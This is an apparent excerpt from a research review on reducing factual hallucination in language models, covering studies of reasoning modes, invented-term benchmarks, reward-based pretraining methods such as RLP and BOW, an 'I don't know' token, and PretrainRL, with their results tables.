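Some models can answer either directly or after a written chain of thought, so researchers can compare the two modes with the same parameters. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this on TriviaQA for five sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Right both ways | Corrected by thinking | Overturned by thinking | Wrong both ways |
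|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.3% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 63.0% |
| 4 billion | 34.0% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 48.1% |
| 8 billion | 44.7% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 36.1% |
| 14 billion | 52.4% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 30.4% |
| 32 billion | 54.9% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 28.6% |

Thinking raised accuracy at every model size. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, although on 7.5% of questions the model answered correctly without thinking and incorrectly with it. For example, when asked which country administers Christmas Island, a model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

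Some of these reversals would have happened without thinking, because the program sampled answers at random in both modes and two direct answers to the same question would sometimes differ. Comparing pairs of direct answers would show how many reversals thinking caused. Still, the reasoning in the overturned cases often contained remarks such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", which suggests that thinking sometimes led the model to reject a fact it could recall. This fits the distinction between derivable and arbitrary facts, since further reasoning adds no new evidence about an arbitrary fact such as who administers an island.

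The proposed remedy, MARGO, is a form of reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes six answers with thinking and two direct answers without it. A correct answer earns 1 point and any other answer loses 1. Training then favours answers that score above the average of all eight. Including direct answers makes training penalise wrong answers after thinking more heavily when thinking reduces accuracy. Suppose direct answers are always right and answers with thinking are right half the time. The expected average is 0.25, so a wrong answer after thinking falls 1.25 points below it. If all eight answers used thinking, the expected average would be 0 and a wrong answer would fall only 1 point below it.

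MARGO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six factual tests from 27.6% to 29.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, with thinking always on, reached 27.9%. MARGO preserves a model's ability to recall facts it has learned, but its reward treats an abstention like a wrong answer, so it doesn't train the model to abstain when it can't recall the answer.

### Questions about things that don't exist

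Jung and Gonen (2026) tested abstention more directly in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They recombined parts of real names and technical terms into 62,411 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Because the terms are invented, the benchmark counts every answer other than an abstention as a hallucination. A Gemini model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with those of human judges.

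The table shows how often some of the 23 models hallucinated on a sample of invented terms. Jung and Gonen classify GPT-OSS-20B (at both effort levels) and the distilled DeepSeek model as reasoning models.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
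| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more. The table supports this only weakly because it compares different model families, and Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, did worst. The two rows for GPT-OSS-20B are a cleaner comparison because they use the same model, and more reasoning reduced its hallucination rate. But the figures include only outputs that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran past the length limit, so the two rows may not cover the same questions.

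The difference between the columns is more informative because it shows that GPT-OSS-20B often failed to use information it had. The model usually recognized that a term didn't exist when asked directly, but it often gave a place of origin when the question assumed the term existed. A base model would fail in the same way if it wrote "unpredictable" and still gave a birthday.

Jung and Gonen also compared invented terms with real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and test set, abstention rates on invented terms correlated strongly with those on rare real terms (0.78) and only weakly with those on common ones (0.31). The benchmark is therefore probably some guide to how models handle rare facts. But models that abstained most on invented terms, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so their low hallucination rates may partly reflect a general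 tendency to abstain.

The researchers read 64 abstentions and found false claims about related subjects in 11 of them. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", one model replied that no such event was widely known, then described a train accident at Los Angeles airport that never happened.

### Thinking helps models find errors

Reasoning is more clearly useful when a model checks existing text. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, altered facts in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, then asked models to find and correct the errors. Five Qwen3 models were, on average, better at both tasks with thinking than without it.

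One passage said that Samsung's television service ran on the webOS operating system. With thinking, a model caught the error by recalling that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen. Reasoning can help with this task because the model can compare each claim with what it remembers, but this can only work for facts the model has stored. Web search results generally helped more than thinking did, as one would expect if missing knowledge was the main obstacle.

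Qiu and colleagues also let models answer "uncertain". On descriptions of invented people and things, thinking made the Qwen3 models choose that option less often and call more of the descriptions false, which was always the correct answer. A model that called everything false would score 100% on this part and 50% on the altered-passage part, where half the passages were accurate. Qwen3-8B scored close to this in English, with 95.9% and 53.8%. A higher score on invented subjects may therefore reflect a greater tendency to answer "false" rather than better judgement.

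These results suggest that a model could use reasoning to check an answer after writing it and withdraw claims that fail. Annotated pretraining doesn't provide this use by itself, and these experiments don't test whether training on explanatory thoughts would improve such checking.

### False statements inside the reasoning

A chain of thought can contain false statements even when it ends in the right answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied what happens when reinforcement learning rewards such a chain. In the paper's example, a model writes that Mount Everest might be in Arizona, then rejects the idea and answers the question correctly. The reward depends only on the answer, so training makes the whole output more probable, including the sentence about Arizona.

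They trained six open models on factual questions and extracted false statements from reasoning that had earned a reward. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question in which every option was false, and measured how often a model picked the false statement it had made earlier. After training, models picked it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points.

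The model learned statements it had immediately retracted just as well as those it had not. In a version of the test where "None of the above" was correct, models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had reinforced the falsehood.

The effect appeared in all six models, and a separate measurement of the statements' probabilities gave the same result. But choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than coming up with it, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that their score isn't a rate of hallucination in ordinary answers. Their control also used different questions. False statements from unrewarded answers to the same questions would have shown more clearly that the reward caused the effect.

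Of the post-training results, this one has the most direct implications for annotated text. In half of their experiments, Atmakuru and Goyal began with continual pretraining on articles and stories, but they measured the effect only during the reinforcement learning that followed. Annotated pretraining applies the next-word loss to every token of a thought, so it too raises the probability of any false statement an annotator writes, such as the claim that pigeons are flightless. A later correction in the same thought may not undo this. The effect could be much larger or smaller in pretraining, where a falsehood appears once among billions of tokens and other documents may contradict it.

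One possible remedy is to check the reasoning itself. Li and Ng's method, FSPO, compares each sentence of a model's reasoning with Wikipedia passages on the subject. It rewards sentences that the passages support and penalizes those they contradict, whether or not the final answer is right. Training Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO on 2,000 questions with such passages and 8,000 mathematics problems raised its TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4% and its MATH-500 score from 35.7% to 75.5%. So training that targets both reasoning and truthfulness can improve them together. A similar check could remove false thoughts from pretraining text, but only where a reliable reference exists.

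### Learning unfamiliar facts can damage known ones

Thoughts from a stronger annotator may contain true facts that the smaller model has never learned. Teaching it these facts encourages hallucinations, at least in supervised training. To measure this effect, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first tested what each model knew. They asked every question in 20 slightly different prompts. They treated a fact as known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right, and dropped the rest.

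They then trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, each written as a short question and answer. They held out another set of known facts for testing. The smallest model's accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% as the model learned the format, then fell by about 15 points as it began to learn the unknown facts.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
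|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None to learn | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts, all parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and unknown facts, with self-distillation | About 93% | About 91% |

The first row shows that further training without new facts did no harm. Kaplan and colleagues offer two remedies. If developers only want to teach a format, they can update just the attention layers, which pass information between positions in a text, and freeze the rest. The model then learns the task but almost none of the new facts.

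If the new facts matter, self-distillation works better. The researchers save a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then add a penalty to the loss whenever the model's probabilities drift away from the copy's:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{next word}} + \lambda D$$

Here $D$ measures how far the probabilities have drifted, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it.

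To find the cause, the researchers taught the model facts about invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million facts about places with city-like names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million about places with codes reduced it by no more than 4. Interference is a likelier explanation than a lack of capacity, which should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both cases. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

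The damage was smaller on ordinary instruction data, where held-out accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below its starting level. Pretraining differs even more from the main experiment, because it mixes new facts with a huge amount of text that repeats familiar ones and rarely trains on the same short answer many times.

Raw documents also contain unfamiliar facts, so training on raw text as a control carries much of the same risk. Annotation would increase the risk only if the thoughts added many more unfamiliar facts or caused the model to learn such facts more strongly. Researchers could test this by identifying which facts a base model knows before training, then counting how many of those it still recalls after training with and without the thoughts.

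### Hallucination rates in current models

Recent models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, gave a wrong answer on 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to answer correctly. In late October, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four models can reason at length, so that ability alone can't explain the differences.

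A low hallucination rate doesn't require reasoning or much knowledge. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's listing, MiniCPM5-1B, which answers without reasoning, had the lowest rate, 1%.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Current models do better, but their scores are hard to compare with earlier ones because the October 2026 version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

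None of these figures isolates the effect of pretraining. The models come from different companies and differ in size, training text, post-training and effort settings. Any of these could affect a model's tendency to guess, and post-training is an obvious candidate because it can directly reward or discourage abstention. Isolating the effect of annotated text would require training one model on it and a control on raw text, giving both the same post-training, and counting their wrong answers and abstentions separately.

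## 2025 to 2026: rewarding next-word reasoning, and a second test of word-level thoughts

Next-word training on annotated text teaches a model to copy the annotator's thoughts, including false ones. Researchers can instead let a model write its own thoughts about ordinary text and reward those that help it predict what comes next. Quiet-STaR did this in 2024, and three methods from 2025 use different rewards for the same purpose. Five of the researchers who developed Thoughts of Words also developed one of these methods, BOW. They compared BOW with Thoughts of Words, and this time they also reported scores for models without further training.

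### Rewarding an exact match

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correctly predicting the next token. The model reads the start of a text, writes a chain of thought and then guesses what comes next. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the actual continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each prediction, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

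The researchers started with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. They used a smaller model to skip tokens that were easy to predict. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model got 20.4% of the hardest tokens right when it predicted them directly, but only 1.4% when it reasoned first. After training, it got 23.8% right with reasoning.

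On 200 separate questions with checkable answers, the original model scored 51.2% and the rewarded model 56.3%, a gain of 5.1 points, or about ten questions. A third copy, trained on the same text with the ordinary next-word loss, scored 10.7%. The rewarded model beat that copy by 45.6 points, mostly because the copy scored so far below the original model.

Many of the model's thoughts concern wording. After the words "we can go over some" in a mathematics text, its thoughts covered "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible next words, and the possible layout of the page. Such reasoning may help a model predict the text of textbooks without making it more reliable about facts. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses the next sentence as the target instead of the next token.

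### Rewarding a better prediction

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a thought for how much it improves the prediction of the next token:

$$r = \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the thought, $x_t$ is the actual next token, and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. $\bar P$ is the prediction that a second copy of the model makes without generating a thought first. After each training step, this copy moves 0.1% of the way towards the current model. The copy would become too outdated for a useful comparison if it never changed, but the measured gain would shrink towards zero if it followed the model without delay.

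This reward gives partial credit, unlike the exact-match reward. The researchers used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, and tested the model on mathematics and science. Its average score rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after training on the same text without thoughts. After identical post-training, the original model scored 39.3%, the model trained with thoughts scored 42.5%, and the model trained without them scored 39.9%.

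For a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, but the advantage shrank to 2.8 points after post-training. The original model had scored 54.1% on MMLU despite training on 20 trillion tokens, and post-training raised this to 73.6%. Much of the initial gain therefore probably came from learning how to answer exam questions.

Writing the thoughts takes so much computation that training on 170 million tokens of text with this method used as much as ordinary training on 6 billion. With equal computation, the method still scored higher than ordinary training, and about 7 points higher than the exact-match reward.

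When thoughts were limited to 64 tokens, the model averaged 11.5%, well below its starting score, but with a limit of 2,048 it averaged 42.2%. In the first Thoughts of Words experiment, by contrast, thoughts of about 14 tokens worked best, probably because GPT-4o-mini had condensed finished thoughts, whereas a strict limit cuts reasoning off partway.

Neither Dong and colleagues nor Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested hallucination or abstention.

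### The nurse and the doctor

Shen and colleagues object to rewarding a thought for supporting the one word that happened to come next. In their passage about Mary, the hospital worker, such a reward could turn a model's mild preference for "nurse" over "doctor" into a confident claim that she must be a nurse. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) raises the related problem that ordinary text has many valid continuations, so matching the next token is only a rough substitute for matching the checkable answer to a mathematics problem.

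BOW instead asks the model to describe the whole range of plausible next words. The model reads the passage and writes this description without seeing the next word. A second model, called the scorer, then tries to predict the word from the description alone. Its parameters stay fixed. The basic version, BOW-Core, uses the probability that the scorer gives to the actual word as the reward. The full version, BOW-Reg, subtracts a penalty:

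$$R = P_J(w \mid \tau) - 0.1 \sum_v \big| P_J(v \mid \tau) - P_J(v \mid C) \big|$$

$P_J$ is the scorer's probability, $w$ is the actual next word, $\tau$ is the description and $C$ is the passage. The sum runs over possible next words $v$ and is large if the description makes the scorer's predictions very different from those it would make from the passage. This often happens when the description narrows to one answer too early.

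The scorer calculates the first term without the passage. Otherwise, it could predict "nurse" from the passage and ignore the description. An ideal scorer with access to both would give every description the same reward. The exact-match reward has a similar weakness, since a model can earn it by guessing the word from the passage, even if the thought it writes is irrelevant.

To compare the rewards, suppose that passages like Mary's continue with "nurse" 60% of the time, "doctor" 30% and "therapist" 10%, and that the model predicts these shares without thinking. A broad thought lists all three jobs and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A narrow thought that Mary is clearly a nurse raises "nurse" to 96% and lowers the other two to 2% each. The model guesses "nurse" after either thought. For simplicity, assume that BOW's scorer assigns the same probabilities as the model.

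If the next word is "nurse", the narrow thought receives a reward of 1 under exact matching, $\ln(0.96/0.60) = 0.47$ under RLP, 0.96 under BOW-Core, and $0.96 - 0.1 \times (0.36 + 0.28 + 0.08) = 0.89$ under BOW-Reg. The last column below weights the reward for each outcome by how often that outcome occurs.

| Reward | Thought | "nurse" | "doctor" | "therapist" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
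| Exact match | Broad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Exact match | Narrow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| RLP | Broad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLP | Narrow | 0.47 | −2.71 | −1.61 | −0.69 |
| BOW-Core | Broad | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| BOW-Core | Narrow | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| BOW-Reg | Broad | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| BOW-Reg | Narrow | 0.89 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.51 |

When the next word is "nurse", RLP gives the narrow thought a higher reward than the broad one, as Shen and colleagues warn. Over many similar passages, though, the broad thought gets the higher average reward, because the logarithm lowers the reward so much for confident mistakes. BOW-Core gives the narrow thought the higher average reward, and the penalty in BOW-Reg is too small to reverse this. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty discourages narrowing only if the favoured word is less than about 20 percentage points more likely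 than the words it displaces. In this example, Shen and colleagues' objection therefore applies more to BOW's reward than to RLP's.

Actual training may not preserve these averages. BOW uses a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several thoughts about the same passage and usually divides their rewards by how much they vary. A large loss then counts no more than a small one, so training can favor the narrow thought because "nurse" is right 60% of the time. Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't divide the rewards this way.

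When a birthday is unfamiliar and all 365 dates are equally likely, RLP gives an average reward of −2.28 to a thought that puts 90% probability on one date, and 0 to a thought that admits ignorance. BOW-Reg also gives the admission a higher reward. The exact-match reward averages 1/365 for guessing any date and is 0 for declining to guess. RLP and BOW-Reg might therefore discourage invented dates inside thoughts. But neither tests whether a model abstains when a user asks for the date, and neither checks thoughts against the facts, as rewards for factual accuracy do.

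### The second test of Thoughts of Words

In a 2026 revision, Shen and colleagues compared BOW with five alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, both already post-trained. They used about 45,000 positions from narrative prose where GPT-4.1-mini had judged that predicting the next word required some inference. For example, it would keep "socks" after "to stay warm, I put on a pair of" if the narrator had received socks earlier, but drop "of" after "a pair".

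One alternative, selective training, follows Rho-1 and trains on the chosen words without adding thoughts. Another adds Thoughts of Words annotations at the same positions. A third uses an exact-match reward, a fourth uses a simplified version of RLP's reward, and the last is the original model without further training.

The researchers tested every version on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using each model's most common answer from ten attempts at each question. The table gives accuracy in percent on TruthfulQA and the average over the other nine, which cover commonsense, science, general knowledge and reasoning.

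| Further training | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, other nine | LLaMA, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.65 | 70.2 | 60.47 | 67.8 |
| Selective training, no thoughts | 53.98 | 63.6 | 9.55 | 39.4 |
| Thoughts of Words | 57.16 | 69.2 | 28.64 | 35.7 |
| Exact-match reward | 61.08 | 67.0 | 53.12 | 62.4 |
| Simplified RLP reward | 65.73 | 70.1 | 58.63 | 67.8 |
| BOW-Core | 63.28 | 70.4 | 58.75 | 69.3 |
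| BOW-Reg | 66.83 | 71.3 | 60.22 | 68.2 |

On TruthfulQA, Thoughts of Words beat selective training by 3 points with Qwen and 19 points with LLaMA, but it left Qwen 7 points and LLaMA 32 points below their starting scores. The comparison with selective training alone could have made these results look like a reduction in hallucination. The 2024 experiment has this limitation, because Xu and colleagues compared annotated text with raw text and didn't report scores for the original models.

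That doesn't mean the 2024 models also ended up worse than they began. They were base models, so they had no post-training to damage, and training on raw text doesn't always harm a base model. In the RLP experiment, it left Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score almost unchanged, although the model's MMLU score fell from 50.1% to 42.0%. The second test does show that beating a model trained without thoughts isn't evidence of improvement over the original model.

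Thoughts of Words did better than selective training on TruthfulQA, but on the other nine tests, LLaMA did slightly worse with it than with selective training. The thoughts were also not the only difference between the two methods, since selective training applied the loss only to chosen words.

BOW-Reg mostly preserved what the models could already do. On TruthfulQA, it scored 2.2 points higher than the original Qwen model, or about 18 of 817 questions, and a quarter of a point lower than the original LLaMA model. These differences are too small to show that BOW reduces hallucination, even in the limited sense that TruthfulQA measures. Choosing positions at random instead of carefully lowered BOW-Reg's average over all ten tests by only 0.3 points for Qwen and 1.1 for LLaMA.

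### Wrong beliefs or missing answers?

Shen and colleagues attribute LLaMA's low scores after selective training and Thoughts of Words to "abstentions and degenerate generations", but don't report how often either occurred. Such failures could plausibly explain the 9.55% on TruthfulQA, because a model that guessed would score higher.

Thoughts of Words was meant to make models more cautious, but LLaMA with the method declined questions it could previously answer, so it hadn't learned to recognize when it lacks a fact. Its CommonsenseQA score fell from 77.1% to 22.3%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

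Another test by Shen and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They turned questions from five benchmarks into unfinished sentences, each with single words as options for completing it. One was about where a shark lives before someone catches it. The model wrote a thought about the next word, and BOW's scorer used that thought to choose an option. The table compares these results with LLaMA's ordinary answers, in percent.

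| Test | Own answer, original | Own answer, Thoughts of Words | Scorer's choice, original | Scorer's choice, Thoughts of Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 77.1 | 22.3 | 84.7 | 87.8 |
| PIQA | 85.2 | 60.1 | 83.6 | 88.7 |
| StrategyQA | 69.3 | 46.8 | 54.2 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.3 | 34.3 | 73.2 | 79.0 |
| WinoGrande | 59.6 | 45.1 | 56.9 | 66.3 |

When the scorer chose, LLaMA trained on Thoughts of Words beat the original model on all five tests. It could still write informative thoughts about the next word, so the training had mainly damaged its ability to answer questions in the usual form. After selective training, LLaMA did badly even when the scorer chose, getting 40.7% on CommonsenseQA. These results support the 2024 claim that word-level thoughts can teach useful reasoning, but the scorer test didn't include TruthfulQA.

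Missing answers are a weaker explanation for Qwen's decline. With Thoughts of Words, Qwen improved slightly on six of the ten tests, so it could evidently still answer multiple-choice questions. It lost 7.5 points on TruthfulQA, 8.5 on BBH's difficult reasoning tasks, 5.8 on MMLU and 3.4 on MMLU-Pro. Training on stories may have weakened the tendency Qwen acquired in post-training to reject popular misconceptions. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but counting unanswered questions would help to test it.

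### How the second test differed from the first

The second test did not repeat the 2024 method exactly.

| | 2024 test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Base models | Models after post-training |
| Text | Web and mathematics pages | Narrative prose |
| Annotated words | Chosen at random | Chosen because they required inference |
| GPT-4o's view of the next word | Hidden while it wrote the thought | Shown |
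| Checking and shortening | Separate steps by GPT-4o-mini | None, but GPT-4o aimed for about 20 words |
| Multiple-choice prompt | Three solved examples | No examples |

Showing GPT-4o the next word removed a safeguard Xu and colleagues had considered important. GPT-4o could still label a word unpredictable, but the selected words tended to be ones readers could infer, so these labels were probably rarer than in 2024. In the first experiment, LLaMA2-7B improved on the hallucination tests only when its training text included these labels. The second test may therefore have weakened the part of the method most likely to reduce hallucination.

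The new prompt only described the answer format, and the lack of examples may also have hurt the annotated models. Running the original annotation process on these two models, with both prompts, would show how much of the decline came from the changes.

### Recognising more than one possibility

Thoughts of Words did better on ambiguous language. Shen and colleagues used SharedRef, which tests whether a model notices that a reference could apply to more than one person or thing, as in "Anna told Julia that she had won", where "she" could be either woman. They also asked models for simple definitions of words with several meanings, such as "bank", and counted how often the answer gave only one meaning. The figures are in percent.

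| Further training | Qwen, ambiguous references correct | Qwen, only one meaning | LLaMA, ambiguous references correct | LLaMA, only one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 48.2 | 14.1 | 28.2 |
| Selective training, no thoughts | 36.1 | 41.1 | 28.4 | 85.4 |
| Thoughts of Words | 66.5 | 37.7 | 15.9 | 36.2 |
| Exact-match reward | 56.4 | 48.5 | 13.7 | 25.0 |
| Simplified RLP reward | 15.4 | 61.1 | 15.9 | 28.2 |
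| BOW-Core | 50.7 | 44.4 | 21.2 | 8.6 |
| BOW-Reg | 78.9 | 31.9 | 29.1 | 7.4 |

With Qwen, Thoughts of Words raised the score on ambiguous references by 30 points, more than any method except BOW-Reg. With LLaMA, it barely changed that score and made single-meaning definitions more common. The Qwen result is some evidence that word-level thoughts can teach a model to notice when a text leaves a question open. That skill differs from recognising a gap in its own knowledge, because the model can find both readings of "she" in the sentence.

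The results only partly support the objection to rewarding a single word. The simplified RLP reward made Qwen worse on both measures, but the exact-match reward improved its handling of ambiguous references and hardly changed its definitions.

A model that describes a broad range of next words can still be poorly calibrated. In a study of 150 passages, people judged which Qwen models best described the range of plausible next words. They chose BOW-Reg for 83% of the passages and the original model for 48%. When they judged which descriptions matched the word they expected, those figures were 41% and 69%. One passage described a patient with suspected sepsis and ended with the instruction to "initiate broad-spectrum", where the next word is almost certainly "antibiotics". BOW-Reg's description also mentioned antivirals, further tests and starting a drip. To state fewer falsehoods without withholding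 correct answers, a model needs low confidence in any one date for a stranger's birthday but high confidence in "antibiotics" here.

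## 2024 to 2026: changing the training target to discourage false statements

A model can learn to be unsure about a stranger's birthday without writing out its thoughts. Ordinary training always raises the probability of the word that comes next in the text. Developers can change that target, or rewrite the training text to state the same facts in many ways. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tried several such alternatives to explanatory annotation for reducing hallucination, and most of them targeted factual errors more directly.

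### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a single new token to a model's vocabulary, meaning "I don't know". They then continued pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's most probable next token is wrong, training moves part of the target from the actual token to the new one. The share it moves is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{P(\text{actual token})}{P(\text{most probable token})}\right),$$

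and the loss becomes

$$L = -(1-\lambda)\ln P(\text{actual token}) - \lambda \ln P(\text{"I don't know"}).$$

If the model's first choice is right, $\lambda$ is zero and the actual token keeps the whole target. The loss then also penalizes any probability on the new token.

Suppose a document says that the invented composer was born in Prague, and the model gives Vienna 60% and Prague 15%. Then $\lambda = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.375$, so training pushes the model towards 62.5% for Prague and 37.5% for "I don't know".

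The new token never receives more than half of the target probability for any one word, but it can still become the most probable answer. Birthdays vary from person to person, so when the model doesn't know someone's birthday, the rest of the target is spread over 365 dates. The model can end up giving nearly 50% to "I don't know" and about 0.14% to each date.

The method is much less effective against repeated falsehoods. If 60% of documents wrongly give Vienna and 40% give Prague, the trained model assigns roughly 60% probability to Vienna, 30% to Prague and at most 10% to the new token, so it still answers Vienna.

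Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens from The Pile, and trained a raw-text control on the same sample. They tested both on short factual completions from TriviaQA, PopQA (which includes many obscure subjects), and three parts of LAMA, an older collection. The table gives results per 100 questions, with the numbers of wrong answers calculated from the reported precision and recall.

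| Test | Correct, control | Correct, with new token | Wrong, control | Wrong, with new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 35.2 | 20.5 | 64.8 | 5.7 |
| TriviaQA | 52.2 | 52.0 | 47.8 | 19.7 |
| LAMA, Google-RE | 48.8 | 40.6 | 51.2 | 16.5 |
| LAMA, T-REx | 69.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 8.5 |
| LAMA, SQuAD | 48.0 | 44.3 | 52.0 | 17.2 |

On TriviaQA, the model avoided 28 wrong answers and lost almost no correct ones. On PopQA, it avoided 59 wrong answers but also gave about 15 fewer correct ones, a loss of two fifths of the control's correct answers. The PopQA result is a net benefit if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

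Because these figures separate wrong answers from abstentions, they are better evidence about hallucination than anything in the Thoughts of Words experiments. But much of the benefit can be had without training. One comparison method draws several answers from the original model, groups them by meaning and abstains unless more than half fall into one group. It left 9.3 wrong answers per hundred questions on PopQA and 24.1 on TriviaQA, with about as many correct answers as the trained model. The new token removed only about four more wrong answers per hundred than this method, though it also avoids generating several answers to each question.

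The training can also fail. Without the limit of one half and the penalty, models learned to predict "I don't know" almost everywhere. Even with both, the two smallest models tested (70 million and 160 million parameters) lost much of their ability to recall facts. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model predicted no tokens correctly.

### The new token and the "unpredictable" label

The "unpredictable" label in Thoughts of Words depends on whether GPT-4o could guess a word. The new token instead depends on the predictions of the model being trained, which are a better guide to what that model has learned. If the model confidently predicts Einstein's birthday, training discourages "I don't know" there, even if the passage contains no clue to the date. If GPT-4o would recall an obscure date but the smaller model being trained wouldn't, the smaller model still learns to abstain.

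Another difference is that a model trained on annotated text can still invent a date after a label expressing doubt. With the other method, the model can output the new token where the date would go, and a program can stop generating text when the token appears.

Like the label, the new token can mark a place where several wordings would fit as well as one where the model lacks a fact. When Cohen and colleagues tested summarisation, they had the program ignore the new token because it was so likely to turn up in long text. The summaries were nearly as good as before, but the model couldn't flag false statements in them. They suggest applying the changed loss only to words such as names. An annotator model could help select those words without having to write explanations.

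### Lowering the probability of likely falsehoods

Liu and colleagues object that abstaining only conceals gaps in a model's knowledge, and that models trained to abstain may do so too often. Their method, PretrainRL, published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, is designed to teach the model the missing facts instead. It looks for facts to which the model gives a low probability and for the false answers to which it gives a higher one.

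One of their examples is the question "What is the capital of Arno?", presumably about the former French department of that name in Tuscany. The correct answer is Florence, but a model may say Rome. The procedure works as follows:

1. A program collects the model's most probable answers using beam search, which extends several promising answers at once instead of only the best one.
2. It removes the correct answer, then counts which false answers come up most often across questions of the same kind, here questions about capitals. It keeps the top 20.
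3. For each question, it draws five of these 20 and pairs each with the correct answer. One pair might be Florence and Rome.
4. Training uses each pair to make Florence more probable relative to Rome, and also applies the ordinary next-word loss to the correct answer.

For this pair, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(0.1\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{Florence})}{P_0(\text{Florence})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{Rome})}{P_0(\text{Rome})}\right]\right) + \lambda L_{\text{next word}},$$

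where $P_0$ is the model's probability before training, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\lambda$ is now a fixed weight.

Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 5% to Florence and 40% to Rome. The first term is 0.693. It drops to 0.489 if Florence rises to 50% and Rome falls to 4%, but also if Florence stays at 5% and Rome falls to 0.4%. The first term alone can therefore lower Rome's probability without raising Florence's, and Milan might take Rome's place. The second term is meant to raise Florence's probability.

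The formula adds the two terms, so removing the bias and learning happen together, although Liu and colleagues describe the removal as coming first.

The table gives accuracy on PopQA in percent and shows the effect of each term.

| Further training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 16.3 | 23.7 |
| Pairs only | 9.7 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| Next-word loss only | 30.0 | 38.5 | 13.4 |
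| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7 | 48.6 | 50.2 |

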